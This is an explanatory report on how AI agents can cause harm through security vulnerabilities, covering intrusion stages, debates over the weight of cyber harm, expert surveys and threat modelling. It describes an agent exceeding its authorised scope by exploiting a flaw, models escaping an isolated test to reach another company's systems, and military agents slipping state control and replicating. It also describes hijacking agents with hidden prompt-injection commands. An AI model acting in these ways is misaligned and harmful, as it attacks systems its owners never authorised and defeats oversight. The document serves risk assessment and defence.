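# Assessing the harm AI agents can do through security vulnerabilities

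## What a security vulnerability is and how an AI agent can use one

A security vulnerability is a flaw in software, or in its configuration, that lets someone do what the system's owner did not permit, such as reading other people's files or taking over the machine. Criminals and governments have used such flaws for decades to steal money and information and to interrupt services. AI agents, which are AI models connected to tools such as a command line or a web browser, can now carry out some of these attacks. An agent needs only a computer and a network connection to do so, and the harm it could do with them depends largely on how well it can exploit the flaws it encounters.

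### The basic terms

Programmers' mistakes cause many vulnerabilities, but not all. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability*, a reference page from a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates reports of software flaws, defines a vulnerability as any condition or behaviour that allows a breach of a system's security policy, written or unwritten. Under this definition, a vulnerability can come from a careless setting or from two sound systems that interact badly. NCSC's *Common cyber attacks* (2016), a white paper from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, also includes useful features that attackers misuse. Its example is the macro, a small program inside an Office document, which the Melissa worm used in 1999. A default password that an administrator never changed is also a vulnerability.

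An exploit is code, or a sequence of actions, that uses a vulnerability. A patch is a change to the software that removes the vulnerability. A zero-day is a vulnerability for which no fix existed when an outsider found or used it. An n-day is a vulnerability that is already public but still usable wherever nobody has installed the fix. Even a minor vulnerability is a zero-day when a researcher is the first to discover it.

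Two common effects of an exploit are remote code execution and privilege escalation. In remote code execution, attackers run commands of their choice on a machine they can reach only over a network. In privilege escalation, someone with limited rights on a system gains higher ones, typically an administrator's.

A CVE number is a unique label for one catalogued vulnerability. It lets different parties share information about a flaw and know that they mean the same one (CVE Program, *Terminology*). People also use these numbers to count flaws. The count for 2026 had reached 97,664 by mid-November, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025 (Cornelißen, *100.000 CVEs*, 2026). Josh Bressers of the security company VulnCheck attributes most of the growth to people searching code with AI. He may well be right, but the catalogue can't settle the matter because CVE records have no standard tag for flaws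 that AI found (Help Net Security, *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*, 2026).

### The life of a flaw

CVE-2026-1731 followed the usual course of events for a vulnerability, but faster than most. The flaw was in two BeyondTrust products that support staff use to access and control computers remotely, and it let an outsider run commands without logging in.

CERT/CC notes that a flaw can enter a product at any point from design to deployment, and it can then go unnoticed for a long time. Neither attackers nor defenders benefit from it until someone finds it. An AI research agent from the company Hacktron found the BeyondTrust flaw, so defenders could act first. When an attacker finds a flaw first, there is no fix to install, and the attacker can keep using the flaw until someone notices. In 2016, the NCSC put the price of some zero-days, which are flaws with no fix yet,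 at hundreds of thousands of pounds.

A well-meaning finder normally reports the flaw privately to the software's maintainers, who check the report, write a patch and publish it. Checking is the slow part for Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, a data-transfer tool used in cars, medical devices and many other products. In KIOS's *How AI is getting better at finding security holes*, an NPR story from April 2026, he says that his team received 185 reports in 2025 and that fewer than 5% described a real security problem. He was convinced that AI had generated the bogus ones. A few months later, almost all the bad reports had disappeared. About one in ten reports now described a vulnerability, and most of the others described genuine bugs. In three months, the team found and fixed more vulnerabilities than in either of the two previous years.

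When a fix is published, defenders learn that they need to update, but attackers also learn that there is a flaw to exploit, and they can compare the old and new versions of the program to see what changed. Google's Threat Intelligence Group saw one group of attackers exploit the BeyondTrust flaw within four days of its disclosure, and five more groups within seven, Help Net Security reports. N-days like this seem to account for most of the recent growth in attacks. Google counted an average of 10.5 exploited flaws a month in 2025 and 18 a month in the first eight months of 2026, while zero-days rose only from 8 a month to 11, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026). Google suggests that AI tools that analyse patches may have contributed.

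Once a fix is available, defenders still have to install it, and many are slow to do so. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, keeps a catalogue of flaws that attackers have actually used, so these are the obvious ones to fix first. The telecoms company Verizon studied more than 13,000 organisations and found that in 2025 they had fully fixed only 26% of the catalogue's flaws, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time to a full fix was 43 days, according to CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year, making exploits the top entry point* (2026).

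Some vulnerabilities are never fixed. In March 2026 the manufacturer Copeland stopped issuing patches for a controller that supermarkets use to run their refrigeration. VulnCheck published 14 flaws in that controller and saw the first attempt to exploit them an hour and 40 minutes after they appeared in the US national database, according to Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (2026). Owners can do little except keep the device off the open internet or replace it.

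It is hard to say how long defenders generally have, because companies measure it differently. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), a summary of the cases that Google's incident-response firm Mandiant investigated, estimates that the mean time to exploit in 2025 was minus seven days, meaning that exploitation began on average a week before the patch. For the same year, VulnCheck reports a median of 120 days from a flaw's publication to its first exploitation, falling to 80 in the first half of 2026. Both figures can be right, because a few flaws that attackers used secretly for months can pull a mean below zero while hardly changing a median.

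Most flaws are never exploited, and neither figure covers them. Google observed attacks on 0.23% of the flaws disclosed in 2026. VulnCheck puts the exploited share at about 1.4%, based on its own catalogue. The two shares differ widely, but both are so small that the number of flaws a model has found is a poor measure of the harm it could do.

### The stages of an intrusion

An attacker usually exploits a flaw as one step in an intrusion. Security bodies divide intrusions in different ways. The NCSC uses four stages, while MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, lists 15 tactics in its ATT&CK catalogue, each a goal an intruder may have for a particular action. For most purposes, it is enough to divide an intrusion into reconnaissance, entry, wider access and effect.

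Reconnaissance is gathering information about the target, such as what software it runs, which of its machines face the internet, and who works there. Entry is gaining initial access, which an attacker can do by exploiting a vulnerability, but also by using a stolen password or making a deceptive phone call. Exploited vulnerabilities were the entry point for 31% of the breaches in Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026). This was the first time in the study's 19 years that they opened more breaches than stolen passwords did.

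The first machine rarely holds what the intruder is after, so the intruder next tries to widen their access by exploring the network, collecting passwords, gaining higher privileges and moving from one machine to another (lateral movement). This takes time and leaves traces, which gives defenders another chance to catch the intruder. In the cases Mandiant investigated in 2025, intruders had been inside for a median of 14 days before anyone detected them. In espionage cases, the median was 122 days.

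The effect is what the intruder set out to achieve, such as copying data, altering or deleting it, encrypting it for ransom or stopping a service. The groups that exploited the BeyondTrust flaw raised their privileges, copied data out and installed more malicious programs, some of which used the victims' computers to mine cryptocurrency. A patch does not undo any of this. In September 2026, when attackers were exploiting a different product, Mandiant's chief technology officer, Charles Carmakal, advised that product's users to check for signs of compromise before updating, because patching alone might leave the intruder inside.

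### What an agent adds to a chatbot

A chatbot only produces text, so someone who asks it how to test a server for a known flaw still has to run the commands, read the output, work out what went wrong and ask another question. An agent does these steps itself. The software around the model, known as a harness, runs each command the model writes and returns the output, which the model uses to write the next command. The cycle continues until the agent reaches its goal or uses up its budget.

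*From Thinker to Society* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent security, divides an agent into four parts: perception, a language model that reasons and plans, memory, and action through tools. Memory lets the agent keep track of a long task. Because the agent can act, a mistake that would have been a wrong sentence in a chat window can become a deleted file or an unauthorised payment.

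Computer security is unusually well suited to trial and error, because an exploit usually works or fails within moments and the machine's response often contains a clue to the reason. An agent that is wrong most of the time can still succeed if each attempt takes little time and computing power and nobody is monitoring the failed attempts.

An operator can also run a hundred copies of an AI agent without recruiting and training a hundred people. Skilled human attackers are scarce, and each can work only so many hours a day. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, points out that a fully autonomous system could work around the clock and on many targets at once. Each copy needs computing power, though, and copies of the same model will tend to fail in the same places.

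### Finding, exploiting and intruding

Hacking involves at least three abilities, and a model can have one without the others. For example, a model that is good at finding flaws may not be good at breaking into networks.

Finding a flaw only requires recognising that a program can misbehave in a way that affects security. To exploit it, an attacker must also steer the misbehaviour towards something useful, and do so reliably on a machine whose other protections may get in the way. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told NPR that models had overtaken humans at finding bugs, but added that "Finding bugs is not making the bugs exploitable." Part of his reason was that the leading developers' safeguards stop their models from writing attack code, which is a restriction on what the models are allowed to do more than a limit on their ability. The same story, as carried by KIOS,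 describes Anthropic's Mythos Preview as also better than its predecessors at devising exploits.

An intrusion is hard in a different way, because it takes many steps on a network the attacker has never seen, and a clumsy step may alert the defender. Suppose an intrusion takes ten steps and an agent succeeds at each with probability 90%. It then completes the whole intrusion with probability 0.9^10, or about 35%. If it gets a second try at every step, its success rate rises to 99% per step and about 90% for the whole intrusion. These numbers are invented, and they assume that tries are independent and that a failed try has no consequences, which is doubtful on a well-monitored network. The example still shows why retries matter so much, and why an agent that does well on single steps can do poorly on whole intrusions.

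Attackers can also break into a system without discovering a new vulnerability. The NCSC observes that they generally begin with common tools and publicly known flaws. If they have a stolen password, they may not need a flaw at all. A model that has never discovered a vulnerability might therefore still be capable of an intrusion, so an assessor has to test for discovery and intrusion separately.

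### Three routes to harm

The most familiar route is misuse, in which a person directs an agent to attack something. The person may be a novice who could not have managed it alone, or an expert who wants to work faster or attack more targets. Developers try to prevent this with safeguards, such as training the model to refuse and monitoring what users ask of it. These measures are much weaker for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, because users can remove the safeguards.

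In a hijacking, by contrast, an outsider takes control of an agent whose user means no harm. A company might give an agent access to its email and files so that it can do office work. The agent reads documents and web pages written by outsiders, who can hide commands in them. The language model receives this material and its user's instructions as text, with no firm boundary between them, so it may follow the hidden commands. Zhang and colleagues list this among "confused deputy" attacks, in which a program with legitimate authority uses it on behalf of someone who has none. The attacker may not need to break into the company's systems, because the agent already has access to them. Attackers can also take control of an agent through ordinary vulnerabilities. Google counted more than 1,500 flaws in AI-related software disclosed in 2026, half of them in the frameworks that connect agents to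 their tools and to one another, but it has confirmed attacks on only a handful of AI-related flaws so far.

An agent can also do harm when no attacker is involved. Every agent has a scope, the set of systems and actions that its operator has authorised, and it may exceed that scope while pursuing an ordinary task. For example, an agent repairing a failing program may lack permission to read a file it needs, notice a flaw in the system that guards the file, and use the flaw to read it. The system's owner has then suffered an attack that nobody asked for. The Frontier Model Forum reports a related distinction in some developers' risk frameworks, between deliberate misuse and "unintentional hazards" arising from a model's cyber capabilities.

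These routes call for different remedies. A model that refuses every malicious request offers little protection if the user's request is innocent but an email the agent reads during the task contains malicious instructions, and none if nobody intends harm. Limits on what the agent can reach help in both of those cases, but they do little against a person who runs the agent on their own computer and sets the limits. The routes can also combine, as when an outsider hijacks one company's agent and uses it to attack another.

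## How much weight cyber harm deserves beside physical harm

People who compare the dangers of AI often rank physical harm first. A robot can injure someone and an engineered virus could kill millions, while the owner of a hacked computer usually loses money, time or privacy. Some researchers think this ranking has led their colleagues to neglect AI agents that attack computers. Others think such attacks already get more attention than the harm they have caused so far justifies. An assessor's view on this affects how much effort they spend testing a model's cyber abilities, and how bad a result has to be to change a decision.

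### Virtual agents and physical damage

In *Generative AI Agents in Autonomous Machines*, a study of AI in robots and self-driving cars, Jabbour and Janapa Reddi (2024) take the usual view that physical agents need higher safety standards than virtual ones. Physical agents move a robotic arm or steer a vehicle, so their mistakes can injure people. Virtual agents produce things like text, images and music. They may flatter a user or leak copyrighted material, but the paper describes their risks as "generally confined to non-physical harms".

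This is reasonable for the agents they had in mind, since a chatbot that invents a fact usually does less damage than a car that fails to notice a pedestrian. Their paper is about robots, and they mention virtual agents mainly to define its scope. But their definition leaves out an agent that can run commands on other people's machines, some of which operate physical equipment. Such an agent doesn't need a body to cause physical harm, because it can use the pump or power switch that a machine already controls.

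Long before today's AI models existed, the Stuxnet worm showed that a cyberattack can do physical damage. A worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine, and this one targeted industrial control systems, the computers that run equipment such as pumps and valves. In 2010 it reportedly damaged 1,000 centrifuges at Iran's enrichment plant in Natanz, forcing the plant to take them out of service, according to Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, also cites attacks on the Colonial fuel pipeline in the United States, on the electric grid and on hospitals.

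The harm cyberattacks do to people is harder to count than the damage they do to machines. If an attack locks a hospital's records, doctors may postpone operations, and some patients may get worse while they wait. Nobody can say for certain how a particular patient would have fared without the attack. Official counts therefore probably miss some of the injuries and deaths that cyberattacks cause, though this doesn't mean the missing number is large.

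Chin compares cyberattacks with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons on seven dimensions, such as whether the harm is intentional and whether it follows directly from the act. The two risks match on six dimensions and differ on who carries out the attack, since people carry out CBRN attacks but an AI system might carry out a cyberattack alone. Chin also considers the path from a cyberattack to harm less direct, because the result depends on what the attacker hits. The lack of a physical step therefore makes cyber harm look milder, but it also removes a point at which the attacker would need a person's help.

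### The argument that cyber harm gets too little weight

Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, argue that two groups of researchers have each overlooked a serious danger from fully autonomous agents that states build to plan and carry out cyberattacks. They mainly fear that a state will lose control of its agent.

AI safety researchers worry about losing control of AI, but Dubber and Lazar think they mostly imagine a future superintelligence and seldom explain how it would cause harm. Military ethicists write about actual weapons, but mainly physical ones that select and attack targets by themselves. They ask who is responsible when such a weapon kills the wrong person, and whether a machine should decide whom to kill.

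An armed drone that escapes human control soon runs out of fuel and ammunition, and without maintenance it breaks down. Dubber and Lazar therefore compare a single rogue weapon to an industrial accident. They accept that an AI system controlling nuclear weapons could do far more damage, but they think people understand that danger well, and they note that nuclear-armed states have signalled a shared preference for keeping AI out of launch decisions.

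Software needs no fuel or ammunition, and it can copy itself. Dubber and Lazar credit this observation to Paul Scharre, who has written about autonomous weapons. But they complain that he and most security writers treat AI as a way to do ordinary hacking more efficiently. They think it could also produce a new kind of catastrophe, for two reasons.

States have a motive to aim AI agents at electricity, fuel and water, since threatening those services gives them leverage over a rival. A small state might also want a "dead hand", a system that retaliates automatically after an enemy has destroyed the government. Competition would push states to field such agents before testing them properly. An agent that had spread copies or pieces of itself across many networks could also survive the loss of some of them, and defenders could never be sure they had found them all.

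Dubber and Lazar also think such agents would be harder to ban than nuclear weapons. Fissile material is hard to make and move, but code leaks. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools from the US National Security Agency, and other attackers soon used them. A ban would also be hard to verify, because a state that reveals an exploit to inspectors gives its rivals the chance to fix the flaw.

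### What the argument establishes

Dubber and Lazar's best-supported claim is that by early 2025 AI could help with almost every part of an intrusion. They use a seven-stage model from the defence company Lockheed Martin, which divides an intrusion more finely than the four stages described earlier, and cite an AI tool or a reported use for each stage. For example, government hackers had used language models to translate stolen documents and to ask how to gain higher privileges.

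It supports much weaker conclusions about whole intrusions. Some of the examples are research prototypes, and in others a person asked a chatbot for advice and then did the work. Tools that each work in their own demonstration may still fail when combined, because errors accumulate over a long chain of steps. Dubber and Lazar admit much of this. They call autonomous decision-making inside the target the weakest link, and they knew of no public evidence that anyone had deployed a fully autonomous agent of the kind they describe.

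The self-healing network of copies is conjecture. To run one model in pieces on machines scattered around the world, its operator has to send a lot of data over slow and unreliable connections. Dubber and Lazar think a well-resourced state could solve this engineering problem within a few years. They may be right, but they don't demonstrate it, and they don't estimate how many people would die or how much money would be lost. To conclude that a widespread infection would cause a catastrophe, one has to assume that many utilities would fail at about the same time and stay down long enough to matter.

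The contrast with physical weapons rests on the point that an AI model needs no ammunition, but a model does need chips and electricity. Lohn points out that the most capable systems depend on expensive chips from very few makers and on large data centres that need a lot of power and cooling.

Size also makes a difference. NotPetya, a destructive worm that spread around the world in 2017, took up a few hundred kilobytes. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, a copy would take up 2.8 terabytes, millions of times as much as NotPetya.

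Dubber and Lazar anticipate part of this objection. They list several breaches in which intruders moved hundreds of gigabytes before anyone noticed, and they suggest that an agent could put full copies only on machines with idle chips and leave tiny programs elsewhere. This is a fair answer to the claim that defenders would spot the traffic, but the agent would still depend on powerful machines. There are fewer of these than ordinary computers, and their owners can switch them off. A much smaller model would avoid most of this constraint if it were still good enough at hacking.

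### The case for giving it less weight

In the 2025 Transformer article *AI cyberrisk might be a bit overhyped*, John Halstead, a research fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI, says that NotPetya was potentially the costliest cyberattack in history, at $10 billion. Even very large attacks, he says, usually cost hundreds of millions. These losses are serious for the victims but small next to those from a war or a pandemic, which is partly why Halstead's team takes a calmer view of cyber risk.

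Dubber and Lazar use the same event to support the opposite conclusion. They put the combined damage from NotPetya and WannaCry, another 2017 worm, at more than $14 billion, and stress that neither program could adapt to what it encountered. They suggest that if such simple code did that much damage, a program that could read responses and adjust its exploits might do much more.

Which reading is better depends on what kept past losses down. If attackers lacked skill or staff, AI could make larger losses possible. If losses stayed low mainly because victims recover fairly well, better attack tools would change less. Attackers may also have held back, and Lohn warns against relying on that restraint. The record comes from a period of relative peace between the major cyber powers, so it is weak evidence of how they would behave in a war. Terrorists have had fewer reasons to hold back, but until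 now they have mostly lacked the skill.

Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, objects to using past records here at all. She tells Transformer that nobody has data on a technology this new, and that people may feel safer than they are. Her objection is a good reason to widen the range of estimates, but it doesn't show how far to widen it, and it would apply to almost any new technology.

The base-rate argument would also make biological weapons look like a minor danger, although people usually consider them graver than cyberattacks. Chin's historical example of a biological attack is the series of anthrax letters in the United States in 2001, which killed five people and infected 17 others. Biological attacks deserve more weight than that case alone suggests because natural pandemics have shown how many people a pathogen can kill. Nothing comparable has happened with software. It seems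 that a sceptic can consistently rank biological harm above cyber harm only by looking beyond the record of deliberate attacks, and must then allow the same for cyber harm.

Perhaps the best reason to give a typical cyberattack less weight than a physical one is that its damage is easier to undo. Unlike a death, the loss of a company's files can be reversed if there is a backup. Lohn observes that defenders can limit the worst possible damage in advance by keeping secure backups, manual ways of working and paper ballots, and by leaving the most dangerous systems off the internet.

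Those protections have gaps. An intruder may destroy the backups along with the originals, as in an election attack that Dubber and Lazar imagine. Backups also can't make stolen secrets secret again or replace a wrecked machine. AI could also weaken the fallbacks. Lohn points out that nobody can drive a self-driving car by hand after an attack if it has no steering wheel, and that people may lose the skill to use manual controls where these still exist. Dubber and Lazar recommend much the same protections as Lohn describes, but say that operators often neglect them because of the cost.

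Bruce Schneier, a security technologist at Harvard, has a different reason for calm. He told Transformer that attackers and defenders can both use AI to find vulnerabilities, but defenders fix the ones they find. He can imagine that within ten years the tools that turn source code into working programs will check for flaws automatically, so developers fix them before release.

Schneier is optimistic about the long run but calls the period before it "kind of scary". Many organisations are slow to install fixes, as Verizon's figures showed, and some equipment no longer gets any. Software that developers can update centrally may see the improvement he expects years before a water company's old controllers do. Lohn examined nine common arguments for an attacker's advantage and nine for a defender's, and concludes that AI will not favour either side across the board.

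Tom Johansmeyer goes further than Halstead or Schneier. In *AI and Cyber*, a 2025 commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, he argues that fear of AI-driven attacks repeats an old mistake. Two analysts at the research organisation RAND announced in 1993 that cyberwar was coming. About 20 years later, the scholar Thomas Rid argued that it had never happened and probably never would, and Johansmeyer considers Russia's cyber operations in Ukraine disappointing. He notes that warnings about AI often rely on words like "could" and "may". He thinks exaggeration draws attention away from problems such as food security and natural disasters, and may lead states to escalate.

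So many predictions have failed that the next one should be treated with caution. But Johansmeyer's argument is most persuasive against claims about war and extinction, and cyberattacks can do a lot of damage while falling far short of either. The case of Ukraine may also have another explanation. Lohn mentions a suggestion that Russia's hackers had too little time to prepare before the invasion, and faster agents might remove that limit.

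### What has changed since these statements

Halstead and Schneier also relied on what AI could do in 2025. Halstead thought a catastrophic attack required ability close to that of a general human-level AI. Schneier said the results of simply telling an AI to break into a network were so far "not zero, but they're not great".

Later events have weakened that part of the sceptical case. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a state-sponsored group had used its coding agent against about 30 organisations. The agent did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work, as Woodward and Rogoyski recount. However, only a few intrusions succeeded, and the operators had to check the agent's output because it invented results.

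In July 2026 a joint British and American government assessment tested models on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours to get through. With their safeguards switched off, the strongest closed models completed the whole intrusion in six or seven out of ten attempts. The same month, OpenAI disclosed that its models had reached the production systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a test that was meant to be isolated.

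The record of damage has changed much less. None of these events had reported losses close to NotPetya's, and the simulated network was weakly defended. Woodward and Rogoyski add that the campaigns seen so far exploited familiar weaknesses, such as unpatched systems and default passwords, and that AI does not yet provide access to systems with sound basic security. Their own account of the Hugging Face incident casts doubt on that last claim, since the models there used a previously unknown vulnerability. For now, Halstead's point about past losses still holds, but Schneier's observation about what AI can do is outdated.

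### What a panel of 272 experts expected

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which specialists directly compared cyber harm with other dangers. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The panel had 272 members from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025.

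The study covered 24 risks over the following five years. The experts rated only risks they knew something about, and 84 of them claimed expertise in the "weapons & cyberattacks" category. For each risk, an expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity. They did this twice, once assuming that governments and companies would carry on as before and once assuming that governments and companies would make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk.

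The severity scale covered ten kinds of harm. Three of them matter most here:

| Level | Harm to people | Financial loss | Damage to infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | Brief local disruption |
| 2. Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | For example, a power cut across a city |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | For example, hospitals unable to function |
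| 4. Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million | $100 million to $10 billion | For example, several cities without power |
| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | For example, several countries without power |

Weapons and cyberattacks had an average severity rating of 3.49, level with the two other highest-rated risks. The experts gave the category a 21.0% chance (95% confidence interval 15.1% to 27.5%) of causing a catastrophe within five years if governments and companies carried on as before, and a 12% chance with practical mitigations. Of all the experts, 26.8% included it among the three risks that worried them most, a higher share than for any other risk.

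The category covers autonomous weapons and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as well as cyberattacks, so this result doesn't prove that experts give cyber harm great weight. An expert who thought a cyber catastrophe almost impossible could still have given a high number because of engineered pathogens. Another category, "dangerous capabilities", groups cyber-offence with deception, weapons development and several other abilities. The study gives no separate figure for cyberattacks, so it can't settle whether experts underweight them.

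There are also reasons for some caution about the 21% as a forecast. The panel gave every one of the 24 risks at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, even with mitigations. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried about it, and that specialists tend to give higher probabilities to extreme events than forecasters with good track records do. Earlier forecasting tournaments produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, although they used stricter definitions of catastrophe, in one case 800 million deaths. The ranking is not much more certain than the probabilities, because the top five risks are within 0.05 points of one another.

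### How the unit of counting decides the weight

Chin notes that leading developers generally test for cyber capabilities alongside CBRN ones, and that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI names cyber offence as one of its systemic risks. If developers and regulators do underweight cyber harm, the cause is therefore more likely to be how they measure harm and where they set thresholds than a failure to consider it.

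In the Delphi study, Saeri and colleagues first set the threshold for a catastrophic financial loss at $10 billion. After trying out the scale, they raised it to $100 billion, because some risks already cause more than $10 billion in damage every year. For the yearly damage, they cite an estimate of the cost of cybercrime that Halstead co-wrote. That estimate is compatible with his claim about single attacks, since it adds up a year's worth of damage. But someone who hears only the claim about single attacks will think that cyber harm is rather small.

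The change also left a gap in the scale. NotPetya's $10 billion in damage is at the top of "severe", and a loss of $50 billion would not fit any level.

How the scale equates money with lives also affects the comparison. It treats both a loss of $100 billion and the deaths of a million people as catastrophic. Taken literally, that values each life at $100,000, far below what governments in rich countries commonly use when they decide how much to spend on preventing a death. Saeri and colleagues warn that their anchors may not be equivalent. Here the mismatch makes cyber harm rank higher relative to physical harm, because an attack that causes financial losses can reach the top level more easily than a weapon that kills. On a scale that counted only deaths, nearly every known cyberattack would rank close to the bottom.

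Chin defines a catastrophe as something like several million deaths or severe disruption to the global social and political order, so a purely financial loss would count only if it severely disrupted that order. Dubber and Lazar borrow a looser definition from the legal scholar Richard Posner, who describes enormous losses, often with a large non-monetary part, and places the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami near the lower end. Readers need to check which definition an assessment is using when it calls a harm "catastrophic".

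An invented example shows how much can depend on a threshold for single events. Suppose that over five years model A creates a 5% chance of one attack that costs $100 billion, while model B leads to 400 additional attacks a year that cost $50 million each. The expected losses are:

- Model A: 0.05 × $100 billion = $5 billion
- Model B: 400 × 5 × $50 million = $100 billion

Model B does 20 times as much expected damage as model A, and its total damage equals model A's worst case. But each of its 2,000 attacks reaches only the third level of the scale, so a policy based only on single events of $1 billion or more would restrict model A and allow model B.

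It is reasonable to treat concentrated losses as worse, because the victims of 2,000 separate attacks can borrow, claim insurance and hire specialists while the rest of the economy keeps working. One attack that costs $100 billion might disable the banks, insurers and specialists as well. The total for model B also assumes that criminals would not have carried out its attacks anyway. If they would have carried out most of them, the total is much smaller, but it is hard to find out how many.

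An assessor can avoid the worst of the problem by reporting both the largest plausible single event and the expected total over a stated period, with deaths and money listed separately. It also helps to estimate how long recovery would take. If two attacks each cost a hospital $50 million, but one closes the emergency department for a day and the other for a month, the second will probably do more harm to patients.

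## Setting out which attacks to assess

Before assessors can estimate how much harm an attack would do, they have to specify the attack. Asking whether a model "can hack" is too vague, since a model that helps a spy agency break into a ministry's network may be no use to a gang trying to extort a dental practice. Threat modelling makes the question narrow enough to test by setting out in advance who might attack what, how, and where an AI model would make a difference.

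### The steps of a threat model

The Frontier Model Forum described the procedure in its report of February 2026. Assessors typically begin with the worst plausible outcomes, such as a destructive attack on a water supply, which they collect from past disasters, surveys of specialists and workshops. They then turn each outcome into a concrete scenario with six parts:

1. The actor, including their skill, resources and motive.
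2. The target, and how well it defends itself.
3. The stages the attacker has to get through, usually based on an existing list such as MITRE's ATT&CK.
4. The assumptions, for example that the attacker already owns certain tools or that the victim has no offline backup.
5. The bottleneck, which is the stage that now stops such attackers or costs them the most.
6. The test that would show a model removing the bottleneck.

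The bottleneck matters because help with an easy stage changes little. If a gang already writes convincing emails, a model that writes slightly better ones won't win it many more victims. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) make a similar argument about cost. They think the main danger is that AI will make it cheap to carry out stages that used to take experts months. To find the expensive stages, they studied records of real breaches and asked experts to estimate the relative cost of each stage in historical attacks. They admit that such estimates are subjective, so a published threat model should give its reasons for choosing a bottleneck.

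Nobody can model every attack, so an assessment has to select some. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) combined types of actor, target and method, then narrowed the combinations to nine scenarios. They favoured attacks that have been common in the past, and dropped any that were unrealistic, nearly identical to another, or unlikely to benefit from AI. They rank actors from OC1 (amateur hackers) to OC5 (the most capable states on their most important operations).

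These rules are sensible, but two of them could lead assessors to miss a danger. Preferring common attacks makes new kinds less likely to be assessed, and leaving out attacks that AI probably won't help with assumes part of what the assessment is meant to find out. Assessors can reduce both problems by publishing the scenarios they rejected, with reasons.

### Eight kinds of exploitation

The table compares eight kinds of exploitation that a model could make easier. One intrusion may combine several of them. The entries describe tendencies, and there are many exceptions.

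| Kind | What a model contributes | Who gains most | What still limits the attacker | Typical harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding unknown flaws in widely used software | Searches more code than people have time to read | States and skilled criminals | Building a reliable exploit; defenders who search the same code | Intrusions at many organisations before a fix exists |
| Deriving exploits from patches | Works out what the patch changed and how to use the flaw | Criminals with many possible victims | The time until owners install the patch | Theft and ransom at organisations that update slowly |
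| Using weak settings and stolen passwords | Checks many targets and sorts stolen data | Criminals of low or moderate skill | A second login step, such as a code sent to a phone | Fraud, stolen data, access sold to other criminals |
| Moving through a network | Reads each machine's output and chooses the next step | Groups with few experienced members | Monitoring and barriers between parts of the network | One compromised machine becomes a whole compromised organisation |
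| Tampering with shared software | Looks for poorly protected projects and writes code that seems harmless | Patient, well-resourced groups | Code review and early discovery | Malicious code reaches everyone who installs the update |
| Attacking industrial control systems | Explains unfamiliar equipment | States and other skilled groups | Differences between plants; manual controls | Power or water cuts, broken machines, injuries |
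| Draining smart contracts | Finds and exploits a flaw with little or no human help | Individuals and small groups | The money in the contract; competing thieves | Immediate loss that is hard to reverse |
| Hijacking AI agents | Drafts hidden instructions; searches agent software for flaws | Anyone who can put text where an agent will read it | The agent's permissions | Leaked data and misuse of the victim's own access |

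Unknown flaws get the most publicity. People who already know how to exploit such flaws probably gain the most from them, though this advantage may shrink as models get better at writing exploits. Google says an attacker planned to use an AI-developed exploit widely before Google's researchers intervened.

Flaws found by AI also look more dangerous than others. Half of those Google attributes to AI allow remote code execution, compared with 26% of the rest, according to Help Net Security. Google thinks this is largely because researchers point their agents at infrastructure and other sensitive code, so the figures don't show that AI is better at spotting serious flaws. Like Schneier, deSouza (2026), in *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*, hopes AI will make code more secure in the long run but worries about the period before then.

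ExploitBench comes close to testing whether a model can derive an exploit from a patch. The model receives a flawed version of V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code, together with the patch, and has to produce an exploit. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that Anthropic's Mythos Preview gained full control of the V8 process for 21 of 41 flaws. But browsers usually update themselves, so an exploit for one soon loses most of its value.

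A model mostly saves labour in attacks that use stolen passwords. One scenario that Murray and colleagues chose concerns access brokers, criminals who collect logins and sell them to other groups. A model that helps only with this stage can still increase the total damage, because the buyers carry out the rest of the attack.

Tampering with shared software also lets an attacker reach many users through a single compromise. In March 2026 a criminal group called TeamPCP compromised code repositories linked to LiteLLM, which connects programs to AI models, according to Help Net Security's *Google researchers uncover criminal zero-day exploit likely built with AI* (2026). Widely used software attracts attackers, but its many users also have a chance to notice the malicious code.

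Attacking control systems takes more specialised knowledge. Attackers can use a model to understand a manual, but they can't easily use the model to predict how a particular plant will respond when they close a valve. Murray and colleagues consider attacks in which intruders cross from a facility's office network to its equipment, and assume a group at OC4, one level below the top. They compare a small facility with a large one to see whether AI lets attackers take on bigger targets.

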